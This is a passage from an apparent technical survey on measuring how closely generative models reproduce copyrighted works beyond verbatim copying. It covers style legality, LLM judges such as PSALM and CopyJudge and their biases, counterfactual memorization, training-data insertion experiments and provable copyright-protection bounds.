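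Wang and colleagues try to remove the subject inside the model. They have a language model rewrite each training passage as plain statements, and train a small add-on to a second model on those statements. From the add-on they extract the directions V in the model's internal numbers x that carry the most content. They then subtract these directions before training on the author's own text:

x′ = x − VVᵀx

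This approach improved author identification by up to 29% over the best earlier method. It removes only some of the content, because removing all of it also loses useful information about the author.

A tester can get much of the same benefit from the choice of comparisons. The model should write the same story several times: in the target author's style, in the styles of other authors of the genre, and with no author named. The tester then calculates how much closer each output is to the target than to the others:

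margin = average distance to other authors of the genre − distance to the target

In the function-word example, the imitation is 1.25 from the other comic writer and 0.75 from Osgood's author, so its margin is 0.5. Suppose the same story, written from a prompt that names no author, is 1.1 from the other writer and 1.2 from Osgood's author, a margin of −0.1. Naming the author then raises the margin by 0.6, and neither the plot nor the conventions of comic fiction can explain the increase.

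### Whether style is protected

US copyright does not protect style by itself. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in its litigation with news publishers, states that "nobody owns language, grammar, or style". Style can still indirectly affect how US courts compare two works. A jury that considers their total concept and feel will notice a shared voice. Judge Stein mentioned tone and feel when he let the claim over *A Game of Thrones* proceed, though he tied them to the plot, characters and themes.

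Opinions on EU law differ more. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, which uses a model to rate writing style among other things, interprets the protection of an author's creative choices as including stylistic ones. The European Copyright Society, in an opinion on a pending case about pastiche, held that "pastiche" can't mean the mere imitation of an artistic style. IPKat's *ECS's Opinion on Pelham II and its potential implications for AI-generated pastiches* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that copyright doesn't cover style, so nobody needs an exception to imitate it.

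The Court of Justice decided that case, *Pelham II*, in April 2026. It concerned a two-second rhythm that a hip-hop producer had sampled from the band Kraftwerk. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (CJEU, 2026), the exception covers works that evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use some of its protected elements in a recognizable artistic dialogue. This dialogue can take the form of an "overt stylistic imitation", but the exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism.

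The ruling doesn't settle whether style is protected. Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the Court, had suggested that closely imitating the style of a single work may mean borrowing elements that are original, especially in combination. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that the Court didn't specifically address this point and limited the exception to uses of protected elements.

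Under this test, a high style score could even help a defendant, because a pastiche has to be recognizable to someone who knows the source, whatever its maker intended. TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche? What Pelham II might mean for AI outputs* argues that a generated llama in the style of Gustav Klimt could qualify as pastiche, with gold leaf and ornament as the characteristic elements. But that example assumes that gold leaf and ornament are protected, which is the point in dispute.

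### Where a high score comes from

A high score with a clear margin over other authors in the genre is good evidence that an output resembles one author in particular. It is much weaker evidence that the model learned the style from that author's works during training, because a few samples in the prompt may be enough for the model to imitate it.

Comparing versions of a model can help show whether it learned a style from an artist's work. Using CSD, Somepalli and colleagues found the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in those from version 2.1. They later learned of a report that the developers had excluded his work from version 2.1's training data. This is consistent with version 1.4 having learned his style from his pictures. However, the two versions also use different networks to interpret prompts, so version 2.1 may simply respond less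 to his name.

CSD compares a picture with the average of everything an artist has made, but copyright protects individual works. Even if an output scores 0.9 against an artist's average and the training data explains the resemblance, the artist would still have to find a particular picture whose protected elements the output repeats.

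## Using AI models as judges of similarity

A model judge compares an output with one particular work, as a court does. Researchers give it both works and ask questions about them in ordinary language, and it outputs answers and a rating with reasons. In principle, it could detect the swindle that Wim's story shares with Osgood's and disregard the rain and whiskey that two detective stories have in common. But its ratings depend on how researchers word the questions, and the right answers are hard to establish.

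### Turning a legal test into prompts

The most detailed attempt for text is PSALM (Probing Stylistic Appropriation by Language Models), which Noah Scharrenberg and Chang Sun describe in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. It has ten evaluators, each a set of prompts about one legal or literary concept. Six rate similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot structure, scene sequence and world-building. The other four rate reasons a similarity might be lawful: parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements.

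Suppose someone gives the writing-style evaluator the Osgood and Hester passages. It proceeds as follows:

1. The judge model, GPT-5-nano, answers six narrower questions about the two texts. Each prompt defines a feature, lists what to look for and offers five labels, from clearly different to nearly identical. The question about vocabulary, for example, covers variety, word length and formality, and tells the judge to ignore meaning.
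2. A final prompt lists the six answers and gives each a weight.
3. The judge picks one of five verdicts, scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and writes a justification.

The labels below are invented, and the weights are within PSALM's ranges:

| Feature | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20% | Very similar (0.8) |
| Sentence structure | 20% | Very similar (0.8) |
| Rhythm | 20% | Nearly identical (1.0) |
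| Rhetorical patterns | 15% | Moderately similar (0.5) |
| Paragraphs and connectives | 20% | Very similar (0.8) |
| Tone | 5% | Very similar (0.8) |

The weighted average is 0.795, so the natural verdict is 0.8, but PSALM doesn't calculate an average. The judge receives the weights in its prompt and outputs a score, so a feature weighted at 20% may have more or less influence than its weight. A score of 0.8 would also not be evidence of infringement, because Hester's story imitates only Osgood's style.

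The plot evaluator gives the most weight to the sequence of events, their causes and the overall structure of the story. It should therefore be better than CopyBench's list of events at matching Wim's donkey to Osgood's horse.

Scharrenberg and Sun based the weights on case law and literary theory rather than fitting them to court decisions, and they acknowledge that other legal scholars might choose differently. Some of the legal choices are also debatable. PSALM is meant to reflect EU law, but its prompts on plot and stock elements rely largely on American cases such as *Nichols*. Under *Mio/konektra*, one recognizable creative element can be enough for infringement, and a verdict that combines six features could hide it. The pastiche prompts follow the advocate general's opinion in *Pelham II* and test for skill and tribute, while the criterion in the Court's later judgment is a recognizable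 artistic dialogue. The prompts would be easy to rewrite, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

PSALM also treats stock elements differently from a US court, which would remove them before comparing two works. PSALM tells the judge model to give generic features less weight, and separately rates how generic the two texts are as a whole. The two detective stories might score 0.8 for plot and 0.8 for stock elements, but those scores would not show whether the elements they share are the stock ones.

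### Style scores for copied text

To test PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun took about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 and had language models translate them into modern Dutch and English. They paired each passage with a request for a scene like it and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on the pairs in each language. They then trained the model further to remove the influence of about 130 of the passages, a technique called unlearning.

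The table shows average scores for those 130 passages, with English first and Dutch second. The last column gives the range across both languages. Shared wording combines exact matches, BLEU and ROUGE-L.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Characters, plot, scenes, world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |
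| Parody, pastiche, quotation, stock elements | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.24–0.28 |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning led the models to appropriate style and structure well beyond verbatim memorization, and that the similarity persists "even when exact textual overlap is negligible". The fine-tuned scores can't support this, because nearly all the English outputs and about 90% of the Dutch ones contained the source passage word for word. A verbatim copy has the same sentence rhythm, narrator and plot as the original, so it scores close to 1 on every similarity evaluator.

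The outputs after unlearning are a better test, because none of them contained an exact copy. Their style and content scores were mostly close to 0.3, the score for "somewhat different". In English, the content score was already 0.21 before any fine-tuning. The Dutch scores rose more, from below 0.1 before fine-tuning to at least 0.23 after unlearning, so those models may have kept something of the stories. Scharrenberg and Sun also interpret the remaining word overlap (BLEU and ROUGE scores of about 0.15 to 0.20) as substantial paraphrase. But the two independent reports of the cannery fire had a ROUGE-L score of 0.18, so a ROUGE score in this range can occur without paraphrase.

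Even the Dutch increase may have another cause. According to one part of the paper, the original model received prompts about abstract themes, while the other models received the training questions, which mention characters, settings or events from the source. But another part describes a comparison on identical prompts. If the prompts did differ, some of the shared characters and settings could have come from the questions.

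The paper also reports a statistical test of whether unlearning returned the models to their original state. The averages in its table come from the fine-tuned models instead of the original ones, and from passages that unlearning was supposed to leave alone, so the test provides no evidence about whether style from the removed works remains. A clearer experiment would select outputs with no long shared run of words and compare their style scores with those of the original model's outputs on the same prompts.

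After fine-tuning, the quotation score, one of the ratings for lawful uses, rose to between a third and a half of the maximum because the judge rated copied text as partly resembling quotation. A model that reproduced a passage without crediting anyone could therefore appear to have a stronger defense than one that wrote something new.

### A debate about two pictures

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to pictures, using the abstraction-filtration-comparison test that US courts developed for software. GPT-4o, the judge, responds to one prompt by describing both pictures by composition, theme, color and other elements. In response to a second prompt, it separates the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect from those that remain.

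Three copies of the model then score the similarity of the remaining elements from 0 to 1, each giving a confidence level and a reason. They are shown example pairs that people have scored. Each copy reads the others' answers and may change its own, until the scores are close or five rounds have passed. Another copy reads the result and gives the final score.

Liu and colleagues tested this on D-Rep, a set of picture pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted pairs rated 4 or higher as infringing. They also used three image models to generate pictures of 10 cartoon characters and 10 famous artworks, then picked one infringing and one non-infringing example of each by hand. PDF-Emb in the table is an embedding method trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs.

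| Method | D-Rep | Cartoons | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27% | 52% | 50% |
| SSCD | 44% | 58% | 90% |
| PDF-Emb | 80% | 62% | 82% |
| CopyJudge | 76% | 92% | 93% |
| Always "no" | about 73% | 50% | 50% |

The last row, calculated from the other results, is a point of comparison for CopyJudge's 76% accuracy. CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it found a little under half of the pairs that people had rated 4 or 5, and that a little over half of the pairs it flagged had those ratings. The table also understates how accurate the simpler measures could be, because Liu and colleagues chose each method's threshold for the best F1 score, which doesn't count pairs correctly left unflagged. Pixel distance therefore flagged nearly everything, although it could have reached 73% accuracy by flagging nothing.

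CopyJudge's result on the cartoons is more impressive. It classified 55 of the 60 pictures correctly, although the comparison with SSCD means little for characters in new poses. But Liu and colleagues chose the examples themselves, and clear examples are easier to classify than the borderline cases a court might see.

The artwork result is weaker evidence that the legal steps work. Most of the ten artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, have long been out of copyright. CopyJudge's second prompt includes public-domain material among the things to filter out. A judge that followed this instruction strictly would find no infringement in a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which would count as an error in the test.

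The extra steps improved accuracy modestly. On 200 D-Rep pairs, a single GPT-4o prompt was right 73.7% of the time and the full system 78.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. The time per pair rose from 12 to 89 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge to rewrite prompts until its similarity score fell. For 200 memorized pictures, the average score dropped from 0.87 to 0.47. Since they used the same judge to guide the changes and grade the results, some of the drop could come from pictures that CopyJudge wrongly scored as less similar. Human ratings of the new pictures would show how much of the drop is due to such errors.

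### How consistent the judges are

Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on 50 pairs of short texts that they constructed themselves, one for each verdict of each evaluator, and ran every pair five times. They report that about 95% of the scores agreed with the intended ones. But they counted any score within 0.2 of the intended one as agreement, and two of the four steps between verdicts are exactly 0.2, so a neighboring verdict could count as agreement. The judge picked the intended verdict in 211 of 250 runs, or 84%.

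Most of the larger errors were on borderline pairs. The judge always gave 0 to the pairs designed to be clearly different. When a pair was meant to be "very similar", at least 11 of the 50 runs scored it too low, and for both characters and pastiche, one run scored it two levels too low, as "somewhat different". A dispute that reaches court is more likely to involve a borderline pair than two unrelated texts or two nearly identical ones. The same people wrote the prompts, the test pairs and the expected answers, so the test measures how consistently the judge follows their definitions. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that it can't establish whether a lawyer would agree.

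PSALM's judge gave different answers to the same pair even though the researchers set it to be as predictable as possible. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found the same problem more widely. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Consistency also varied a lot depending on which quality was being rated, so a judge may be consistent on plot but not on tone.

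Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to pairs of texts and then swapped them. On creative writing, the judges favored the text labeled "human" over the one labeled as a language model's work, with shifts of up to 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that identical texts received different scores under different filenames, and recommends scrambling such information before the judge sees it.

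These studies measured preferences rather than similarity, but a similarity judge is often told which text is the source and which is a model's output, and those labels could affect its rating. *BiasScope* (2026) lists two related problems: judges can favor a text because of its position, and can rate the same text differently when told it is a revised version. A tester can check for both by removing the labels and swapping the order of the two works. The six similarity evaluators in PSALM should give the same score after these changes.

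### Famous works

A judge may also recognize the source work. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 rate the literary quality of 30 texts and write out its reasoning. The model named the author or work in six cases, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Of the five opening passages from novels, the four it recognized averaged 9.5 out of 10 and the other scored 8. New passages in the same authors' styles scored lower than the originals (7.8 compared with 9.3), but a researcher wrote them and they were probably worse. Moëll therefore calls the evidence that fame raised the scores suggestive.

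A model judging similarity may compare an output with what it remembers of a famous novel instead of with the passage in front of it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this problem with pictures. Five models correctly answered every question about unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. When the researchers changed a detail, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, average accuracy on counting questions fell to 17%. About three-quarters of the answers matched the familiar version.

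Those models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the error is serious for copyright, because a judge that filled in Mickey Mouse's white gloves from memory would confuse the later version of the character with the one in *Steamboat Willie*. Testers could check for this error by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the score and the stated reason also change.

### What the judges should agree with

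A label or filename shouldn't change a similarity score, so testing whether it does is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether a score of 0.8 is right.

Model judges can match people when the task is well defined. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people rating the accuracy of answers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and the most human-like models agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.82. Legal judgments have been harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the examining committee for a Polish legal exam. The two gave similar scores for style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many weaknesses in the legal reasoning and gave higher marks.

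Agreement between model judges doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three model judges rate analyses of human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlations may be weak partly because the people hardly agreed among themselves. Even so, CopyJudge's three copies of GPT-4o could reach a consensus by making the same mistake.

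A judge that works on human writing may fail on a model's output. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer of answers to German law problems. It passed on answers written by people but failed on those written by language models, although there were too few reviewers to establish the difference firmly. Anyone measuring reproduction would mostly use the judge on model-written text.

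Human ratings of similarity also have problems. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, showed 152 people eight pairs of images and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 7, based only on the works. The group told that the second creator had copied the first work gave an average rating of 4.61, while the group told that the second creator hadn't known about it gave an average of 4.28.

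The effect varied between images. It was largest for two pairs of rugs, the only pairs that individually showed a significant difference, and absent for a pair based on *American Gothic*. In a second experiment, everyone knew that one photograph was a copy of the other. People who heard that the original had taken two months to set up gave the pair 7.21 out of 10, while those who heard it had taken ten minutes gave it 6.71. Information about lost sales made no difference.

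These shifts are small, and Balganesh and colleagues note that an online survey differs from a trial, where jurors spend more time and hear much more evidence. But a jury usually considers whether two works are too similar after hearing evidence that the defendant copied. If the same effect occurs in court, verdicts partly reflect what jurors know about the defendant's conduct, and a model judge tuned to match those verdicts would reproduce the effect. Annotators might also rate a text as more similar to a source work if they know it came from a model trained on that work.

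*An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* suggests that a key factor in which side wins is also how far the court discusses the limits of copyright. Two equally similar pairs of works could therefore have different outcomes because one court filtered out more unprotected material.

Validating the steps separately would be better. Readers who don't know where the texts came from could mark which events, traits and phrases two stories share. Copyright lawyers could then decide which of those are protected, and a different group could judge whether the protected similarities are enough. Researchers could compare a model judge with people at each step to see where it fails. Balganesh and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the law could openly accept moral intuitions about copying as part of the similarity decision. Ratings by people unaware of the copying would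 then be the wrong standard.

### Using the judges anyway

The main argument for model judges is that people can't read enough outputs, but the judges are still slow compared with embeddings. At 89 seconds per pair, CopyJudge would need about a day to compare one generated picture with 1,000 existing ones, working one pair at a time. PSALM uses 68 questions about every pair of texts and requires the source passage in advance. With a large collection, a faster search would have to find the likely sources first, and any source it missed would never reach the judge.

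The other advantage is that a judge gives specific reasons that a lawyer can dispute, whereas the distance between two embeddings comes with none. If the judge rates the two detective stories as similar because both have rain, a midnight visitor and a roll of cash, the lawyer can object that these are stock elements.

A judge's stated reasons may not explain its score, however. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's age influenced verdicts on creative writing, but none of the judges' explanations mentioned them. CopyJudge once gave two pictures of colorful streets 4 out of 5, although its stated reason was that such a common scene made infringement less likely. People had rated the pair 1. The reasons are therefore most useful as claims about the two works that someone can check, whether or not those claims produced the score.

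Model judges are therefore better suited to choosing which outputs people should examine than to deciding how many infringe. Reviewers would read the highest-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest, because the flagged outputs alone would not reveal copied plots that the judge missed.

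## Telling copying from coincidence

A similarity score doesn't show where the similarity came from. If a model writes about a man who sells his brother's horse twice, it may have learned the plot from a story by Osgood or arrived at it some other way. Courts infer copying from access to the original and similarities that are unlikely to be coincidental, but large models are trained on so many works that access alone rules out very little.

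### Five rival explanations

Genre convention explains most of what the two detective stories have in common. A model trained on enough detective fiction will write about rain, whiskey and a midnight visitor without copying any particular story.

A common earlier source can explain even an exact match. Two songs may both quote "Ring Around the Rosie", and two novels may retell the same folk tale. Ruling this out requires searching older works for the shared material, as musicologists do.

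Two independent accounts of an event can share both content and order because they report the same facts. Two reporters covering the cannery fire will both give the town, the day and the nine workers, and both will probably put the fire first.

The resemblance may also come from the prompt, as it partly does when CopyBench's openings name a novel's characters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* that language models give every text a probability above zero, so the right prompt can produce any text.

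Finally, the model may have learned about the work from other texts. A model that never trained on *To Kill a Mockingbird* could still describe Boo Radley if it trained on study guides, reviews and fan fiction. Unlike the other explanations, this one doesn't rule out copying, because a plot learned from a study guide still comes from Harper Lee. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues note in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that a model can take in a work's original expression through a second work that incorporates it.

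Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it is more useful to ask how similar the output would have been if the model had never trained on the source work. CopyBench and the tests of cartoon characters lacked this counterfactual baseline.

### Removing a work from training

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the baseline by comparing models that trained on a text x with models that didn't:

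mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x not in S′]

S and S′ are random selections of training texts, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is how well that model does on x. E stands for the average over many selections and training runs. Zhang and colleagues set M to the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For non-literal reproduction, M could be the similarity between the model's outputs and the source work:

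counterfactual memorization = average similarity with the work in training − average similarity without it

In this invented example, models trained with and without a story receive the same prompt, and a judge scores their outputs from 0 to 1:

| Source work | Trained with it | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detective story | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Osgood's story | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

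A threshold of 0.5 would flag the detective story and miss Osgood's. But models not trained on the detective story score nearly as high, so training on it made little difference. Osgood's story scores lower, but most of its score comes from training. The subtraction cancels the effects of convention, facts, earlier sources and the prompt, which are the same for both groups of models. With only a few models, though, a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), which restates the definition, counts a text as memorized only if the difference is large.

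Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model's training data was a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was included for about 100 models and left out for about 300. They could therefore score every document using the same 400 models.

Unusual texts, such as an announcement in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. A news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, while two reports on stock options, written from the same template, scored about 0.04. A model could learn the template from other reports, so leaving one out of training hardly affected how well the model predicted it. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even models trained on them couldn't predict them.

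Near-duplicates are a serious problem for famous works. If a training set contains thousands of copies of a novel, removing one barely changes the model, so the novel could score near zero for memorization even if the model can recite it. A tester has to remove all the copies to avoid this.

Separating the novel's effect from that of its study guides requires a third group of models. Suppose outputs score 0.60 when the training data includes both the novel and the guides, 0.50 with only the guides, and 0.10 with neither. The novel then adds only 0.10 beyond the effect of the guides, but the whole increase of 0.50 comes from the novelist's work, directly or through the guides.

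### Adding text at random

Nobody is likely to train hundreds of versions of a large commercial model. *Hubble* obtained causal evidence with far fewer training runs by adding text instead of removing it. Its eight main models are a standard version and a version with added text for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

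The texts added to the training data include biographies, test questions, and 1,000-character passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles. They also include one randomly chosen sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases. The researchers inserted each text a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the added texts, so that these counts would be accurate. The added texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

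Choosing the number of copies at random matters because texts that appear often in training data tend to differ from other texts in many ways. They may be famous, simple or widely discussed, and any of these could make a model more likely to reproduce them. With random assignment and enough passages, those added 64 times and those never added are otherwise alike on average, so a consistent difference in memorization must come from the copies.

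Wei and colleagues relied on the same principle in a study of Pythia, an older set of open models. Pythia's data was randomly split into training and test texts, which let them measure the effect of repeating certain sources. The sources themselves were not chosen at random, so they could report only correlations for the effect of including a source.

This approach estimates only the average effect for a group of texts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 400 models to estimate the effect for each document.

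In *Hubble*'s paraphrase test, a pair might consist of "Fire destroyed the Harwick cannery" and "Harwick's cannery burned down". One of the two, chosen at random, is added to the training data, and the model passes if it gives that wording a higher probability than the other. A model might favor one wording because it is more natural, but that wording is the added one only half the time. Without memorization, the pass rate should therefore be about 50%. The models began to favor the added wording with as few as four copies in the training data.

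Such a preference is weak evidence of what a model will write freely. If the probabilities of the two sentences are 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻²⁵, the model prefers one tenfold, but both are too unlikely for a user ever to see. The two sentences also have the same content, so the test measures memory for wording. A model that had learned all about the fire but forgotten the sentence would pass only half the time. To test memory for plots, researchers could write two versions of a story with different events, add one at random to the training data, and count how often each version's events appear in the model's own stories.

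Even for wording, the number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the measure. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset gave the passage a significantly higher probability. A test that required the model to generate the exact text showed no effect until 16 copies. More training data weakened memorization, and memorization of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. The four-copy figure therefore can't be applied directly to commercial models, which train on far more data (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, for example).

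In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a different paraphrase of a biography each time instead of repeating the same text. When the prompt contained only a person's name, the larger model chose the right personal details from a list more often than a model trained on exact copies, at least at high repetition. This suggests that many retellings, such as study guides and fan fiction, can teach content as well as repeated copies of the original can. But when the smaller model had to generate the details itself, the researchers couldn't recover them.

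### A limit relative to a safe model

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the counterfactual baseline to set a limit on what a model may do. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a "safe" one that had no access to that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

Here p is the probability that the model gives an output, and safe is the probability that the safe model gives it. The inequality holds for every output, so it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs. If k is 20 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something too similar to the work, then:

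2²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.001

The model's own chance of producing an output in the set is at most about one in a thousand. The set can contain verbatim copies, close paraphrases or every story with Osgood's double sale. In principle, then, the limit covers non-literal reproduction, and it holds wherever a court sets the threshold for too much similarity.

The limit also accounts for the prompt. If a user pastes in a story and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it too, so the real model isn't treated as the source of the copying. Vyas and colleagues compare this with pasting text into a word processor.

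One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities, q₁ and q₂, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

If one model recites Osgood's story half the time and the other never does, the combined model never recites it. Both models can write ordinary stories about horses, so the combined model can too.

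The protection is much weaker for plots than for wording, because a safe model is more likely to produce a given plot by chance. If it produces the plot once in 10,000 attempts, a k of 20 allows the real model to produce it every time. Longer texts make this worse. In the paper's language experiment, k averaged 0.228 bits per token for the larger of two small models. If those values simply added up, k would be 114 for a 500-token story. That could still rule out a verbatim copy, since the probability of an exact text falls by about 3.2 bits with each token. The probability of a plot doesn't keep falling with length, so a factor of 2¹¹⁴ would leave the plot unprotected.

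Derivative texts can defeat the method. If both halves of the data contain summaries and fan fiction about a novel, both models will know its plot, and taking the lower probability won't remove it. If the safe model retells the plot one time in ten, the real model may retell it just as often, even with k at zero, the strictest setting.

Vyas and colleagues recognize that related texts have to be removed together and suggest grouping them by content or author. They also show that if up to m training texts contain parts of a work, dividing the data into m + 1 sets leaves at least one set without any of it. A novel with 1,000 summaries would therefore need 1,001 models, one for each set. They also suggest training a safe model only on data from before the work existed, which is more practical for measurement because nobody could have summarized the work by then.

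### Objections and replies

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are too strict for copyright because they limit a work's influence on a model even when the model uses only ideas, facts or lawful quotations. They also argue that the tests are too lenient, because protected expression can reach the safe model through another text.

The first criticism also applies to counterfactual memorization. If a model learned from a single newspaper article that nine workers escaped the Harwick fire, removing the article from the training data could make a large difference. This would show where the model got the fact, but copyright doesn't protect facts. A court would still have to filter out the unprotected elements.

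The limit can also penalize originality. Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe a model that ignores its training data and always produces the same original text. This model could fail the test because the safe models rarely produce that text. The originality score for images has a similar flaw.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that no formula can replace copyright law but considers this a weak objection, because a guarantee stricter than the law can still be useful. Cohen sees a more serious problem in the fact that a near access-free model can still copy its training data verbatim.

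One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Every answer can reveal a little about the training data, and Cohen proves that a user with enough prompts may be able to reconstruct all of it. Another is that k can vary from prompt to prompt in the method that combines two models. Suppose one model has memorized Osgood's story and always outputs it when a prompt describes its ideas, while the other has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of producing it. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 10⁻⁴⁰ for Osgood's story and zero for every other output, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the story a probability of 1. The guarantee still holds, but k is about 133 for this prompt, which is too large to rule out copying.

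Cohen constructed these models to show that the definition can fail, and they don't show how often it would fail for ordinary models. Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence from Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's attack on a protected image generator. A single attempt with a training picture's caption produced an infringing output 0.40% of the time, and choosing the closest result from repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. Cohen cautions that the attack tested a modified version of the protection method.

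Cohen also accepts Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal objection that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. So if both groups of models learned the same plot from study guides, a small counterfactual difference is not evidence of independent creation.

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. For each work, it compares the real model with a "clean" model whose training data excludes the work and everything derived from it. The guarantee protects users who would have been very unlikely to copy the work with the clean model. It also accounts for everything a user does with the model, including repeated prompts.

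Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any one training item can affect a model, provides this protection if no work's protected expression appears in more than one item. But the result is weak for large datasets. Ignoring small terms, the risk of copying is at most:

e^ε × N × β

Here ε is the privacy setting, N is the number of copyrighted works in the data, and β is the user's risk with the clean model. With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the risk can be 30 million times β. Someone willing to accept a one-in-ten risk would need a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen puts this β at about one in a million, apparently leaving out the factor e^ε. Cohen considers building a suitable dataset hopeless for training a large model from scratch, but possible for fine-tuning with tens of thousands of items.

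### How much the source helps

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, compare two works by measuring how much easier it is to produce the second with access to the first than without it. Their method doesn't require retraining a model.

The copyright owner submits a computer program that produces the disputed work using the source. The defendant submits one that produces it without the source's protected elements, which the court has already identified. Each program has a cost:

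cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

The derivation similarity is the defendant's cost minus the owner's. These figures are invented:

| Disputed work | Cost with the source | Cost without its protected elements | Derivation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copy of Osgood's story | 150 | 1,000 | 850 |
| The model's detective story | 900 | 930 | 30 |

A program that has the source can reproduce the Osgood passage by copying it and making three small edits, while a program without the source has to spell out nearly every word. The source helps much less with the detective story, because the program without it may also use the rain and whiskey, and both programs have to spell out the new wording.

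The measure can detect some disguised copying that edit distance misses. Changing every name in a long novel produces thousands of edits, but a program that has the original needs only a short list of replacements to produce the altered version. A close paraphrase is harder to assess, because a program must specify the new wording whether or not it has the source. The source supplies only the content and its order, which may save far fewer bits.

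No method can reliably find the shortest possible program. Scheffler and colleagues therefore rely on each side's incentive to submit the shortest one it can find, so the court only has to run the programs and compare their lengths. They report that the results agree with the rulings in several landmark cases, although they knew those rulings in advance. The method leaves the hardest step, separating ideas from expression, to the court, so Elkin-Koren and colleagues aren't quite fair when they object that it overlooks the distinction.

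Applying the method to generative models raises the counterfactual problem again. A developer's honest account of how an output arose would include the model. If that model was trained on the source, the developer can't use it in a program that is supposed to work without the source's protected elements, and would need another model that never had access to them.

### Baselines available to outsiders

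Someone who can't retrain a model can still test several rival explanations. They can check whether the prompt explains the similarity by removing its hints one at a time or by giving it to writers who don't know the work. They can search older works for shared material. They can also check whether the model drew on a novel or on its study guides by looking in the output for minor incidents that the guides leave out.

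An older model can stand in for one trained without the work if its training ended before the work was published. But newer models generally write better, which could raise their scores for other reasons. A second novel, published after both models' training ended, helps correct for this. Here is an invented set of similarity scores:

| | Novel in question | Control novel |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 0.40 | 0.15 |
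| Older model | 0.12 | 0.10 |

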